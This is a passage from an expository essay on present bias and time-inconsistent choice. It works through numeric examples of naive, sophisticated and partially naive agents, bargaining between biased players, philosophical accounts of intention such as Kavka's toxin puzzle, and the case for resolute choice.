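so W₀ = 2.5. Missing a day is then worth 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, the same as exercising. Every self gets 1 after every history, so nobody can gain by starting afresh. This is also the most that such an equilibrium can offer. A self who exercises can never get more than 1, and if no self ever exercises they all get 0. Never exercising therefore fails the test, since it is worth 0 after every history when another equilibrium is worth 1.

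The threat works because the selves who carry it out are no worse off for doing so. If a self rests after a miss, the effort she saves makes up for the weaker future. However, she has to randomise with exactly the right probability even though she is indifferent, which is a demanding requirement for a person deciding whether to go for a run.

### A unique equilibrium that every self would reject

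Even a unique equilibrium may be bad. In *Is a Sophisticated Agent Always a Wise One?*, Zhang (2023) constructs a continuous-time problem in which another strategy is better than the only equilibrium for every self before the final moment.

At each time from 0 to 1, the agent chooses an action α between −1 and 1. Let y be the total of her actions from that time to the end. She incurs costs at the rate c × α × y, where c alternates between 1 and 6 over shorter and shorter intervals. If y is positive, a positive action adds to her total cost and a negative action reduces it.

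A self at a single moment has almost no effect on y, so if y is positive, she chooses −1 and earns as much as she can. But if all her successors do the same, their total is negative, which contradicts the assumption. A negative y leads to a similar contradiction. The only equilibrium is for y to be 0 throughout, so the agent does nothing and her cost is 0.

She could do better by choosing 1 whenever c is 1 and −1 whenever c is 6. This keeps y positive, so she pays at the low rate and earns at the high one. Her total cost from the start is −1/32, and every later self before the end also faces a negative total cost. But the selves who are supposed to pay would rather earn, so they would not follow this strategy.

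When the selves act at separate dates, the last self who has a choice already gets what is best for her in equilibrium, so no other strategy can be better for every self. But another strategy can be better for all the selves before her. In the coupon problem, saving the coupon for the last film is worth 6.5 to both self 1 and self 2, while the equilibrium gives them 3 and 5. Only self 3, the last with a choice, prefers the equilibrium.

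Zhang concludes that a sophisticated agent may be unwise to follow the equilibrium. Prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma have reason to distrust each other, but he sees no reason why a person should treat her future selves as opponents. He suggests that a good strategy should be time-consistent and that there should be no other strategy that every self prefers. His example shows that following the equilibrium can lead to a bad outcome, but it gives the earlier selves no reason to expect later selves to cooperate. Cooperation would require later selves to keep to a plan against their own preferences, as in resolute choice. Naivety can also lead to a bad outcome. In Zhang's second example, the naive agent's behaviour is worse for every self than another strategy.

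### Which type saves more

Foresight does not always lead people to save more, even though saving means giving something up now for a later benefit. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, both types spent 30 of their 60 in the first period. Robert Pollak proved in 1968 that with logarithmic utility, foresight makes no difference under any discounting.

Groneck and colleagues extended his result to utility functions of the form

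u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ),

with logarithmic utility as the case θ = 1. The higher θ is, the more a person dislikes uneven consumption. They found that the sophisticated agent saves at least as large a share of her wealth as the naive one in every period if θ ≥ 1, and at most as large a share if θ ≤ 1. If the two types expect different future behaviour, the difference is strict except at θ = 1.

The table applies their formulas to someone with 60 to spend over three periods, with β = 1/2, δ = 1 and no interest.

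| θ | Naive spending in period 1 | Sophisticated spending in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 40 | 41.4 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 24.9 | 24.6 |

A sophisticated self 1 knows that self 2 will spend too much of whatever she receives. She therefore has a reason to save less, because self 2 will use the money badly, and a reason to save more, because otherwise too little will reach period 3. The second reason is stronger if she strongly dislikes uneven consumption. Groneck and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because it covers only the sophisticated agent, and present bias also changes how much a naive agent saves.

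Their proof compares the two types directly. Let n be the share of the remaining money that self 1 wants self 2 to spend, and let s be the share that self 2 will actually spend. In the three-period case, the naive agent spends no more than the sophisticated one in period 1 exactly when

s(n/s)^θ + (1 − s)((1 − n)/(1 − s))^θ ≤ 1.

If θ is 1, the left-hand side is n + (1 − n) = 1 and the two types spend the same. The left-hand side is an average of two powers, and when n and s differ, it is below 1 if the exponent is below 1 and above 1 if the exponent is above 1. This holds whichever of n and s is larger, so the direction of the bias doesn't matter. A sophisticated agent who is biased towards the future also saves more than her naive counterpart if θ is above 1.

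Estimates of θ fall on both sides of 1. Groneck and colleagues consider 0.5 to 2 a plausible range. Macroeconomists often use values around 2, while some work in finance uses 0.5. In their simulation of a whole life with θ = 2, a sophisticated agent consumes 0.8% less than a naive one at the start and 1.4% more at the end. With θ = 0.5, the differences are much larger, and the sophisticated agent consumes more than the naive one at the start. A campaign to make people aware of their present bias could therefore raise or lower saving.

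The result also holds with risky investments, as long as people of a given age spend the same share of their wealth however much they have. It fails with borrowing limits or uncertain wages, because the share that a later self spends then depends on how much she receives. A sophisticated self can influence that share through the amount she leaves, but a naive self does not think to do so. Even with logarithmic utility, the two types save different amounts if income in the last of three periods is uncertain, though they save the same amount if only income in the middle period is uncertain.

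## Agents who are partly naive or naive only at times

Most people are probably somewhere between fully naive and fully sophisticated. They may know that they put things off but underestimate how much, or they may foresee their delays only some of the time.

### Underestimating one's own bias

In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin introduced a formal model of agents who underestimate how present-biased they will be. A partially naive agent acts on her true present bias β but believes that all her later selves will have a milder bias β̂, which lies between β and 1. She is sophisticated if β̂ = β and fully naive if β̂ = 1.

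At each date she works out, by backward induction, what a sophisticated person with bias β̂ would do at every later date. She takes those actions as settled and chooses her present action by her true preferences. In a Markov decision problem, let Ŵ(s′) be the value, leaving out present bias, of reaching state s′ and then behaving as that imagined person would. She picks the action a that maximises

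u(s, a) + βδ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) Ŵ(s′).

Ŵ is the sophisticated agent's W if β̂ = β, and the naive agent's V if β̂ = 1.

O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a partly naive agent is certain of β̂ and expects her later selves to believe in the same β̂. They call this "complete naivete about her naivete". They argue that if she expected a later self to believe something else, she would be predicting that she will forget what she now knows.

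In the cost version of the film example, β is 1/2 and the costs are 3, 5, 8 and 13. The agent expects self 3 to write the report if 8 ≤ 13β̂, that is, if β̂ is at least 8/13 (about 0.615). In that case, she expects self 2 to write it if 5 ≤ 8β̂, that is, if β̂ is at least 5/8 (0.625). If β̂ is below 8/13, she expects self 3 to wait, so she expects self 2 to compare 5 with 13β̂, which is at least 6.5, and to write.

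| β̂ | Expected at date 2 | Expected at date 3 | Actual strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1/2 to just under 8/13 | Y | N | (N, Y, N, Y) | Date 2, cost 5 |
| From 8/13 to just under 5/8 | N | Y | (Y, N, N, Y) | Date 1, cost 3 |
| From 5/8 to 1 | Y | Y | (N, N, N, Y) | Date 4, cost 13 |

Sarver works through the same example and gets the same results. Self 3 waits regardless of β̂, because she has no later choice to predict.

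With β̂ just above 8/13, the agent is too optimistic about self 3, whom she expects to write the report. This makes her less hopeful about self 2, who she thinks will leave the report to self 3. At date 1 she therefore expects that if she waits, she will write at date 3, at a cost of 8/2 = 4 to self 1, so she writes now at a cost of 3. Once β̂ reaches 5/8, she is too optimistic about self 2 as well. She expects self 2 to write at a cost of 2.5 to self 1, so she waits. Self 2 also waits, wrongly expecting self 3 to write, and the agent ends up writing on the last Saturday.

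A little naivety helps here only from the long-run perspective, since self 1 would rather have the report written at date 2. The agent must also be in the middle row, which covers a range of β̂ only 1/104 wide.

The middle row also shows why intentions, expectations and actions need separate symbols. Self 1 wants the report written at date 2, or at date 3 if it is still undone. She expects self 2 to wait and self 3 to write, but both would wait.

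In the reward version, the agent's behaviour changes at only one value of β̂. If β̂ is at most 8/13, she expects self 3 to use the film coupon, so the plan to wait unravels and she sees the mediocre film at date 1 for a reward of 3. If β̂ is higher, she expects to save the coupon for the last film, so she waits until self 3 gives in and sees the great film for a reward of 8.

### How much a small error can cost

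In the earlier task with 50 dates, β is 0.9 and the cost starts at 1 and rises by 10% at each date. A sophisticated agent does the task at date 2, at a cost of 1.1. An agent with β̂ = 0.91 predicts that waiting one date will seem to a later self to cost 0.91 × 1.1 = 1.001 times as much as acting at once, so she expects every later self to act at once. By her true preferences, waiting one date costs only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as much as acting now, so she waits at every date until the last, when the task costs about 107. If β̂ were 0.905, she would predict, as a sophisticated agent does, that her later selves alternate between waiting and acting, and she would do the task at date 2.

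The investor has no deadline for researching her options, which costs 100 and brings a benefit of 5 a day. Her β is also 0.9, and she is willing to wait two days but not three. If β̂ is 0.92, she thinks her later selves will have the same limit, so she expects to be willing to do the research on every third day. On any such day, the next is three days away, which is longer than she will wait, so she does the research. If β̂ is 0.93, she thinks her later selves will wait one day but not two, so she expects to be willing on every second day. The next such day is then never more than two days away, a delay she accepts, so she never does the research.

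In both examples, a small change in β̂ makes a large difference only if it crosses a threshold. Sarver proves that in any fixed problem, an agent whose β̂ is close enough to β behaves exactly like a sophisticated one. But however close β̂ is to β, in some other problem the two behave very differently and the partially naive agent loses a great deal. For a task whose benefit stays the same, he finds that the agent delays until the end if each cost is at least 1/β̂ times the one before, but less than 1/β times. O'Donoghue and Rabin reached similar conclusions for tasks without a deadline. They argued that economists could go wrong by assuming complete sophistication, even if people are mostly sophisticated.

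### A self who gains from a later self's mistake

A partially naive agent makes the same mistake about her bias at every date. Meder and colleagues describe a hybrid decision maker, who is naive at some times and sophisticated at others. They use this hybrid to model situations in which the decision maker's type is an outcome of the model, and they report that self-deception can be optimal.

The film coupon shows how this is possible, though the example is not from their work. Suppose that only self 2 is naive. She waits, expecting to use the coupon on the last film, but self 3 uses it on the great one, worth 8. A sophisticated self 1 foresees this and waits, because 8/2 = 4 is more than the 3 she can have now. If self 2 were sophisticated too, self 1 would use the coupon at once.

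The table gives the results for every combination of types in both versions. Self 3 acts the same way whether she is naive or not.

| Self 1 | Self 2 | Coupon used | Value to self 1 | Report written | Cost to self 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Sophisticated | Date 1, reward 3 | 3 | Date 2, cost 5 | 2.5 |
| Sophisticated | Naive | Date 3, reward 8 | 4 | Date 1, cost 3 | 3 |
| Naive | Sophisticated | Date 2, reward 5 | 2.5 | Date 2, cost 5 | 2.5 |
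| Naive | Naive | Date 3, reward 8 | 4 | Date 4, cost 13 | 6.5 |

Self 2's false belief about the coupon benefits self 1, who gets 4 instead of 3. It is also good from the long-run perspective, where the payoff is 8 instead of 3. But it hurts self 2, who could have 5 when she holds the coupon and whose mistake leaves her with 8/2 = 4. Self 1 gains nothing from being naive herself. If self 2 is sophisticated, a naive self 1 waits for the last film, self 2 uses the coupon on the good one, and self 1 gets 2.5 when she could have had 3.

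Suppose self 1 keeps a diary that shows she always gives in to the great film, and self 2 will be sophisticated if she reads it and naive if she does not. Self 1 would accept a loss of up to 1 to hide the diary. In the cost version, she would want self 2 to read it, since a sophisticated self 2 will write the report and a naive one won't. Leaving the diary out would be worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 to her. Meder and colleagues cite an article on a related idea, *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, by Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti. Hiding the diary is still much worse for self 1 than commitment, since she would get 6.5 if she could lock the coupon away until the last film.

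The doubtful step in this argument is the assumption that self 2 is wrong about something self 1 knew a week earlier. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule this out by assuming that people don't expect to forget what they know about themselves. Haan and Hauck (2023), in *Games with possibly naive present-biased players*, also rule it out, by assuming that a person expects her later selves to share her present view of her bias. Under that assumption, if self 1 knows that self 3 will use the coupon, she expects self 2 to know it too, so she settles for the mediocre film.

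People forget, and they may be more realistic about themselves when tired than when rested, but it's harder to believe that they can plan such lapses. The diary example requires self 1 to understand her weakness, act to conceal it, and count on later forgetting both the weakness and the concealment.

### What self 1 needs to know about self 2's beliefs

When self 2 is naive, self 1's strategy for the coupon is (N, N, Y, Y). It is coherent because it has one action per history, and every later self will carry it out. Self 2's strategy for dates 2 to 4 is (N, N, Y), which is also coherent. The two strategies differ at date 3, when self 1 expects self 3 to use the coupon and self 2 expects her to keep it.

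O'Donoghue and Rabin would rule out this disagreement, because they impose two conditions on a person's beliefs about her future behaviour. Internal consistency requires each action she expects to be optimal for a person with bias β̂, given the later actions she expects. External consistency requires her to expect the same action at a given date whenever she thinks about it beforehand. A partially naive agent meets both conditions, even though her beliefs are wrong. The hybrid agent fails external consistency, which compares the beliefs of different selves. Coherence concerns only one self's strategy, so it allows different selves to disagree.

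Self 1 needs to know what self 2 believes about date 3 to work out her strategy, even though the finished strategy doesn't include that belief. Suppose she knows that every later self has β = 1/2 but wrongly thinks that self 2 is sophisticated. She will predict that self 2 uses the coupon at date 2, for 5/2 = 2.5, and will use it herself at date 1. She is right about her later selves' preferences and about what will happen at date 3. She is wrong about date 2 only because she is wrong about what self 2 believes, and she loses 4 − 3 = 1 as a result.

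Backward induction needs only a small change to handle this. At each state, the agent checks whether the self there is naive and values the future by V, or is sophisticated and values it by W. Either way, she calculates W(s) for earlier selves from σ(s), the action that self will actually take. In the coupon example, self 2 values waiting by a V of 13, but the true W is 8. The agent uses 13 to predict what self 2 will do and 8 to value the result. She can then discard the 13, so self 2's mistaken belief never appears in the strategy itself.

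### Two players who may misjudge themselves

When two people interact, each may also misjudge how biased the other is, or how biased the other thinks she is. Haan and Hauck propose a solution for games between two present-biased players, called a perception-perfect outcome. Each player has a view of how biased she and her opponent will be in future. She assumes that everyone shares this view, now and later, works out a subgame perfect equilibrium on that basis, and takes the action it assigns to her. At the next date both players repeat this, starting from what has actually happened.

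Each player therefore has one action in mind for each player at each history, but the two may have different equilibria in mind. The actual play combines A's action from A's equilibrium with B's action from B's equilibrium, much as a naive agent's behaviour combines the first actions of successive plans.

Haan and Hauck apply this to a standard bargaining problem. Two players divide a prize of 1. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or makes a counterproposal in the next period. There is no last period. If the players discount each period of delay by factors d_A and d_B, the share that A keeps when she proposes is

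(1 − d_B)/(1 − d_A d_B),

and B agrees at once. The more patient a player is, the larger her share.

Suppose β is 1/2 and δ is 0.8 for both players, so each discounts a one-period delay by a factor of 0.4. Each thinks that from the next period on she will be unbiased and discount by a factor of 0.8, but that the other will still discount by 0.4. Haan and Hauck think this combination is realistic and mention a classroom survey by Fedyk, in which students were far more optimistic about when they would finish their own work than about when their classmates would.

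A makes the first proposal. She thinks that if B rejects it, he will be bargaining impatiently against a patient opponent and will keep only

(1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.2/0.68, or about 0.29.

This is worth 0.4 × 0.29, or about 0.12, to him today, so she offers him 0.12. But B thinks he will be the patient one. He expects to keep (1 − 0.4)/0.68, or about 0.88, which is worth about 0.35 to him today, so he rejects the offer. In the next period he makes her the same kind of offer, and she rejects it for the same reason, so they never agree.

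The problem arises because the players' views differ, not simply because they make mistakes. If both players are sophisticated about everyone, A offers about 0.29 and B accepts. If both are naive about everyone, A offers about 0.22 and B accepts because he makes the same mistakes she does. If each player understands their own bias but thinks the other will be unbiased, they also agree at once, since each offer is better than the other player expected.

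Haan and Hauck find that even the slightest naivety about oneself prevents any agreement if each player is right about the other. The result depends on players learning nothing from an endless series of rejections. They accept that if players did learn, agreement might only be delayed.

They also study two players who take what they like from a common pool in each of two periods and then share the remainder. With β = 1/2 and a particular utility function, each sophisticated player takes 41.1% of the pool in the first period and each fully naive player takes 40.3%. Players who are naive about themselves but not about each other take 47.8% each, because each fears that the other will grab most of the remainder. Judged by first-period preferences, the fully naive players do best, with a utility of 1.070 against 1.065 for the sophisticated players and 0.984 for those who misjudge only themselves.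 As with the coupon, people who expect greed later have a reason to take what they can now.

### Beliefs about what the other player believes

Assuming that everyone shares one's own view is convenient, but it can make a well-informed player do badly. Haan and Hauck give an example with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. A can take 10 now or leave the decision to B. B can then choose an option that pays 24 to A and 9 to himself in the next period. Or he can wait until the next period and then choose between 8 for himself immediately, with 2 for A, and 11 for himself a period later, with 5 for A.

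When the time comes, B will take the 8, because the 11 is worth only 5.5 to him. A sophisticated B knows this, so he values putting off the choice at 8/2 = 4. The other option is worth 9/2 = 4.5 to him, so he takes it, and A gets 24. A naive B thinks he will choose the 11, which is worth 5.5 to him now, so he puts off the choice. He then takes the 8, and A gets 2.

Suppose that B is naive and A knows how biased he will be. Under Haan and Hauck's assumption, she believes that he knows this too. She expects 24/2 = 12 from leaving the decision to him, gives up the 10 and gets 2. In Yianis Sarafidis's earlier method, naive backward induction, a sophisticated player knows that her opponent is naive. A then expects 2/2 = 1 and takes the 10. Like self 1 in the coupon problem, A has to know about someone else's false belief, and Sarafidis's prediction seems more sensible here. Haan and Hauck prefer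 their own assumption because it is consistent and also works for simultaneous-move games, such as the common pool. The choice of method matters less in bargaining, where Akin (2007) used Sarafidis's method and found essentially the same breakdown.

Méder has also worked on two-player games. *Time inconsistency and second-order beliefs over types in extensive-form games*, listed in the University of Groningen's *Z.Z. (Zsombor) Méder, Dr*, models the players' beliefs explicitly and builds its solution concept on the resulting belief hierarchies. The paper finds that naive players' second-order beliefs (their beliefs about what someone else believes) can change the solution even in fairly simple games. Its examples include bargaining and bank runs.

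A bank run example, again not taken from the paper, shows how a naive player's second-order beliefs can matter. B has money in a bank, and A is deciding whether to deposit hers too or spend it now for a utility of 5. If she deposits it, B moves next. He can withdraw and get 10, which forces the bank to sell its loans at a loss and leaves A with only 4. If he stays, A later chooses between withdrawing 10 immediately, which leaves B with nothing, and waiting one more period, after which each of them gets 15. A has β = 1/2, B has no present bias, and δ is 1.

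If A got the chance, she would withdraw, because 10 now is better for her than 15/2 = 7.5. But she is naive and expects to wait. B knows she would withdraw, so he will withdraw first.

A's decision at the start depends on what she thinks B believes about her. If she thinks he shares her belief that she is patient, she expects him to stay. The deposit then seems worth 15/2 = 7.5, more than 5, so she makes it. But B withdraws, and she gets 4. If she realises that B considers her impatient, she expects him to withdraw, even though she thinks he is wrong about her. The deposit is then worth 4/2 = 2, so she spends the money instead.

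A is equally naive in both cases and intends to wait in both. Haan and Hauck's solution allows only the case in which she makes the deposit, because their players always assume that others see them as they see themselves. With explicit second-order beliefs, both cases are possible, and an analyst must know which one applies to predict what A will do. A's strategy still assigns a single action to each history, whether she or B is the one acting.

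## Whether an intention is a prediction and whether it should bind

In the cost version of the film example, a sophisticated self 2 wants self 3 to write the report if it is still undone (i_2(3) = Y), but she is certain that self 3 won't (b_2(3) = N). So far i_2(3) has counted as an intention, but if someone said she intended to write a report next Saturday and knew she wouldn't, her friends would probably say she only wished she would.

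Whether i_2(3) is called an intention or a prediction affects whether self 2 should give it up once she sees that self 3 will ignore it, and whether self 3 has any reason to respect it. It doesn't affect the calculation of U_h. The dispute is about intentions for the future, not about whether self 2 acts intentionally when she writes the report tonight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intentions for the future from acting intentionally.

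### Intentions as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed an influential theory of future-directed intentions in a 1987 book. *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* (Roy 2005) summarises his view that an intention is a fairly stable state that commits a person to acting on it when the time comes and, until then, to considering only options compatible with it. Bratman denies that an intention is just a combination of beliefs and desires. Someone can want two incompatible things, but it would be irrational to intend both.

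Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, turn Bratman's demands into conditions on a decision tree. A person should not intend both to hear Bob Dylan in Paris and to watch a film in Amsterdam tomorrow evening. Her plan must be feasible given what she believes about the world. If she intends an end, she must also settle on means to it.

Self 2's attitude to date 3 conflicts with her beliefs and doesn't guide her plans as an intention would. If she intended to write the report next Saturday, she would keep that evening free and go to tonight's film. Instead she stays in tonight, because she doesn't trust herself next week. On Bratman's view, i_2(3) is therefore a wish. A sophisticated agent's intentions can't include any part of i_h that b_h contradicts.

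But Bratman does not require a person who intends to do something to believe that he will succeed. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, mentions two of Bratman's examples. Someone can intend to move a fallen tree without being sure that he is strong enough. He can also intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home, knowing that he is absent-minded and may go straight past it.

Suppose self 2 thinks self 3 is 50% likely to write the report. Bratman's condition no longer rules out self 2's intending to write it at date 3 if it is still undone. But at the costs given earlier, she should wait only if she thinks self 3 is more than 60% likely to write. She may therefore intend to write it next week without being confident enough to wait tonight, so she still needs b_h as well as i_h.

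Holton finds it hard to see how intentions could help people coordinate, as they are supposed to, if people did not generally expect to carry them out. He also thinks it is unclear why Bratman's intentions would have to be consistent with one another. In the formula for U_h, coordination between selves depends entirely on b_h. However firmly self 2 intends the report to be written, she can leave it to self 3 only if she expects self 3 to write it.

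### Intentions as beliefs

The philosopher David Velleman responds by treating an intention as a kind of belief. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, describes it as a self-fulfilling belief, in which a person believes that she will do something as a result of that very belief. Marušić and Schwenkler argue similarly, in *Intending is Believing*, that to intend to do something is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. Schwenkler gives the example of someone who intends to go to a conference in February. He books a hotel and keeps those days free, which makes sense only if he believes he will be there.

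If intentions are beliefs, i_h and b_h must agree wherever a self has an intention. Self 2 believes that self 3 will wait, so self 2 can't intend for self 3 to write.

It doesn't follow that self 2 intends self 3 to wait, because people foresee many things they don't intend. Van Hees and Roy discuss Bratman's example of two wartime bombers. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that this will destroy the school next to it. Both expect to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends to. If the children were somewhere else, Strategic Bomber would still bomb the plant, but Terror Bomber would have to change his plan.

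The same test works for self 2. If she learned that self 3 was going to write the report after all, she would not try to prevent it. She would be pleased and would go to tonight's film. Her belief that self 3 will wait is a prediction rather than an intention, because it rests on evidence about self 3's preferences and not on any reason in favour of waiting. In the sophisticated strategy from date 2 onwards, (Y, N, Y), she therefore intends the first Y but only predicts the N for date 3.

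A naive self 1 comes closer to having intentions in Velleman's sense. Her practical reasoning leads her to believe that she will write the report at date 2. But her belief is not self-fulfilling, because self 2 makes a new plan and waits.

Self-fulfilling beliefs arise in the earlier variant, where a self loses 2 by departing from the plan she inherited. A plan to write at date 2 would have come true if the agent had adopted it, and so would a plan to write at date 3. Holton points out that a person can affirm either of two incompatible self-fulfilling beliefs and be right whichever she affirms. Velleman thinks this helps to explain our sense of freedom. Without the penalty, self 1 lacks this freedom about date 3, because self 3 waits whatever self 1 believed.

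Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, agrees with Velleman that a person who intends to do something believes she will do it, and with Bratman that an intention is not a belief. He holds that the belief is not even part of the intention. On this view i_h and b_h remain separate, but i_h describes an intention only where the two agree. The formal theory can accept this without loss by keeping i_h and calling it a wish wherever b_h differs. The inequality between U_h(a, i_h) and U_h(a, σ) concerns what a self would impose if she could, which is well defined under either name.

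### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in 1983 that separates the reasons for having an intention from the reasons for acting on it. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if a brain scanner shows that, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, arranging a penalty for not drinking, or forgetting the relevant facts.

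By the afternoon the money is either in the account or not, and drinking only makes you ill, so you won't drink. You can work this out before midnight. On Velleman's view, you then can't intend to drink, because you don't believe that you will. Bratman's condition also rules out the intention, which would conflict with your belief that you won't drink.

The puzzle differs from the film example because your preferences never change. Both at midnight and in the afternoon, you would rather keep the money and stay well. If you could dictate at midnight what you do in the afternoon, you would choose not to drink the toxin. Your i_h for the afternoon, in the formal sense, is therefore "don't drink", however much you would like to have the opposite intention. Your preferences determine i_h, so you can't change it in return for a prize. The billionaire must be paying for something else, either a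 commitment or a belief.

Naivety therefore does not help. A naive agent now wants not to drink, so she expects not to drink and gets no money. If the scanner checks for a sincere belief that she will drink, a different mistake would help, as the table shows.

| Agent | Expects to drink | Drinks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not feel bound by plans, and knows it | No | No | No money, not ill |
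| Feels bound by plans, and knows it | Yes | Yes | Money, ill for a day |
| Wrongly thinks she will feel bound | Yes | No | Money, not ill |

The person who misjudges herself gets the best result. She can't arrange this deliberately, because Kavka excludes the methods she might use.

Van Hees and Roy represent the puzzle as a tree in which forming the intention is a separate move. They require a plan to follow the path with the highest payoff, which is to form the intention to drink and then not drink. They also require plans to be consistent, meaning that anyone who plans to form the intention to drink must also plan to drink, so no plan meets both requirements.

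They prove that the conflict extends beyond the toxin puzzle. In any tree where a person can choose to form an intention and will later have an alternative to the intended action, some assignment of payoffs makes the requirements incompatible. They also note that similar effects matter when people return favours. Suppose you will help me today only if you think I intend to help you tomorrow. I then gain from the intention before I have to act on it.

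### Plans as beliefs in game theory

Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, formalize a version of the belief view. They describe a player by her behaviour, which is what she would in fact do at every history, and her type, which determines what she believes at each history about everyone's behaviour, including her own. Her plan consists of her beliefs about her own actions, that is, the probability she assigns at each history to each action available to her there.

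When a player observes something she thought possible, she must update these beliefs by the usual rule for conditional probability. If she observes something to which she gave zero probability, she adopts new beliefs, which her type also specifies. Her beliefs about other players must not depend on what she herself has done.

Rationality then requires both optimal planning and consistency. A player plans optimally if each action in her plan is best for her at that history, given the later actions she plans and her beliefs about others. She is consistent if her behaviour matches her plan at every history. Battigalli and De Vito therefore count a mismatch between plan and behaviour as irrational, even if the plan was optimal.

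Keeping the two parts separate allows for deviations from a plan. In one of their examples, Ann can take an outside option or go in. If she goes in, she and Bob choose at the same time between a Chopin and a Mozart concert. Suppose Bob is sure that Ann plans to stay out, and that she would choose Mozart if she were in. If he then sees her go in, he may conclude that she slipped and will follow the rest of her plan, so he expects Mozart. This explanation is typical of backward induction. Or he may use forward induction and conclude that she went in on purpose, which would make sense only if she hoped for Chopin. Most models of this kind can't express the first explanation, because in them players always do what they plan.

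Self 3, discussed earlier, raises a similar question. She finds the report undone, although the sophisticated strategy was to write it at date 2. In this framework she knows how she reasons, so she can't explain the delay by supposing that she had a different plan, and she has to conclude that she deviated from the one she had.

For later histories, a plan in this sense therefore corresponds to b_h and not to i_h. Battigalli and De Vito give an example. Before going in, Ann thinks Bob is more than 75% likely to choose Chopin. Once in, she would think it less than a third likely, although her own move tells her nothing about him. She predicts that she would then choose Mozart, so she plans to stay out. They remark that she would like to commit to going in and choosing Chopin if she could. That wish is her i_h, but it is not part of her plan and does not appear elsewhere in her type.

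The same is true of self 2 in the cost version. Her plan has N at date 3, and her wish for a Y appears nowhere. An analyst who knows her payoffs can infer the wish by asking what she would do if she could bind self 3. But if self 3 unexpectedly wrote the report, the decision maker would count as irrational in the model for departing from her plan, although self 2 would have got what she wanted.

A naive agent plans optimally by her present preferences, so she fails only the consistency test. Battigalli and De Vito discuss a stricter extension of their theory to changing preferences. It requires the plan to be an equilibrium between the selves, so each planned action must be best by the preferences she will have when she takes it. In the cost version, the naive self 1 plans to write at date 3 if the report is still undone. That is not best for self 3, so she fails this requirement too. Battigalli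 and De Vito suggest calling planning that meets the requirement sophisticated instead of optimal, since an earlier self may prefer a different plan.

Battigalli and De Vito also defend treating a person differently from a group. Models with several selves usually assume that everyone predicts everyone else correctly, whether the selves belong to one person or to several. Battigalli and De Vito assume only that people know themselves, so agreement between different people's expectations has to follow from further assumptions about their beliefs. This division is reasonable, but it takes the sophisticated agent as the starting point, and the evidence of broken resolutions suggests that self-knowledge needs explaining too. They do consider a slightly weaker self-knowledge assumption, under which a player may not know how she would revise her beliefs after a surprise. Her plan would then cover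 only the histories she thinks possible, and she would complete it if a surprise occurred.

### Predicting one's own choice

*Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (Bonanno, 2018) quotes an old objection to including beliefs about one's own actions in a theory of choice, the philosopher Isaac Levi's claim that "the deliberating agent cannot, before choice, predict how he will choose". If self 2 were already certain that she would write the report tonight, she would no longer regard going to the film as a real possibility and would have nothing to deliberate about.

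Bonanno builds his models to respect this claim. When a player has to move, she has beliefs about what will or might happen after each available action, but none about which action she will take. An observer can then judge whether her choice is rational by comparing it with the beliefs she had before choosing. If two players with the same beliefs choose differently, one may be rational and the other not.

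The formula for U_h(a, b_h) already works this way, because the present action a is a variable that the self tries out and b_h covers only later histories. Battigalli and De Vito's plans do include a belief about the present action, but this need not conflict with Levi's claim if the belief describes the agent's state of mind after she has finished planning.

Levi's claim does not rule out forecasts of one's own later choices. When self 1 decides whether to wait, she is not deliberating about what to do at date 2, because self 2 will decide that. Self 1 can therefore have evidence about that choice, as she can about the weather. Bonanno's models allow such forecasts, since each possibility a player considers is a complete course of play, including any later moves of her own.

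A person who thinks she can settle her later actions now treats them as something to choose rather than predict. Van Hees and Roy quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who imagined, as an extreme idealisation, a person whose only decision is how to live. While she deliberated, her whole strategy would be open and she could not predict any of it. Present-biased selves are not usually in that position, because each can reconsider the strategy. According to the theory of resolute choice, they should not always do so.

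### The case for resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and later carries it out because she adopted it. She may do so even where she would have chosen differently if she had reached that point without a plan. McClennen therefore rejects an assumption behind backward induction, that an agent should treat the rest of a decision tree as a new problem.

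In the cost version, self 1's best plan is to write the report at date 2, or at date 3 if it is still undone. A resolute self 2 follows this plan, so she writes the report and misses the good film, at a cost of 5. If she could rely on self 3 to be just as resolute, waiting would cost her only 4, so she gives up 1 by following the plan.

The obvious objection is that self 2 has no motive to do this. Self 1's preferences are not hers, and the plan appears nowhere in U_2. She would follow the plan without being resolute if it were best for her, and otherwise the fact that she once adopted it seems to give her no reason to follow it. One could give her a motive by adding a penalty for breaking plans, as in the earlier variant, but then she would be maximising a different utility function, and the plan would matter to her only because she dislikes breaking it.

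In the cost version, the objection makes no difference to what a clear-sighted agent does, provided that all the selves care equally about plans and self 2 knows it. Let k ≥ 0 be the cost that a self feels when she breaks the plan. If k is below 1.5, self 3 would wait, because 6.5 + k is less than 8, and waiting then costs self 2 at least 6.5. If k is 1.5 or more, self 3 would write the report (assuming that she keeps the plan when indifferent), and self 2's cost of waiting is 4 + k, which is at least 5.5. Either way, self 2 does better to write the report at date 2, at a cost of 5.

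Self 2 would gain by waiting only if she ignored the plan and self 3 obeyed it. She would be refusing to give up 1 for the plan while relying on self 3 to give up 1.5. A naive self 2 makes much the same mistake.

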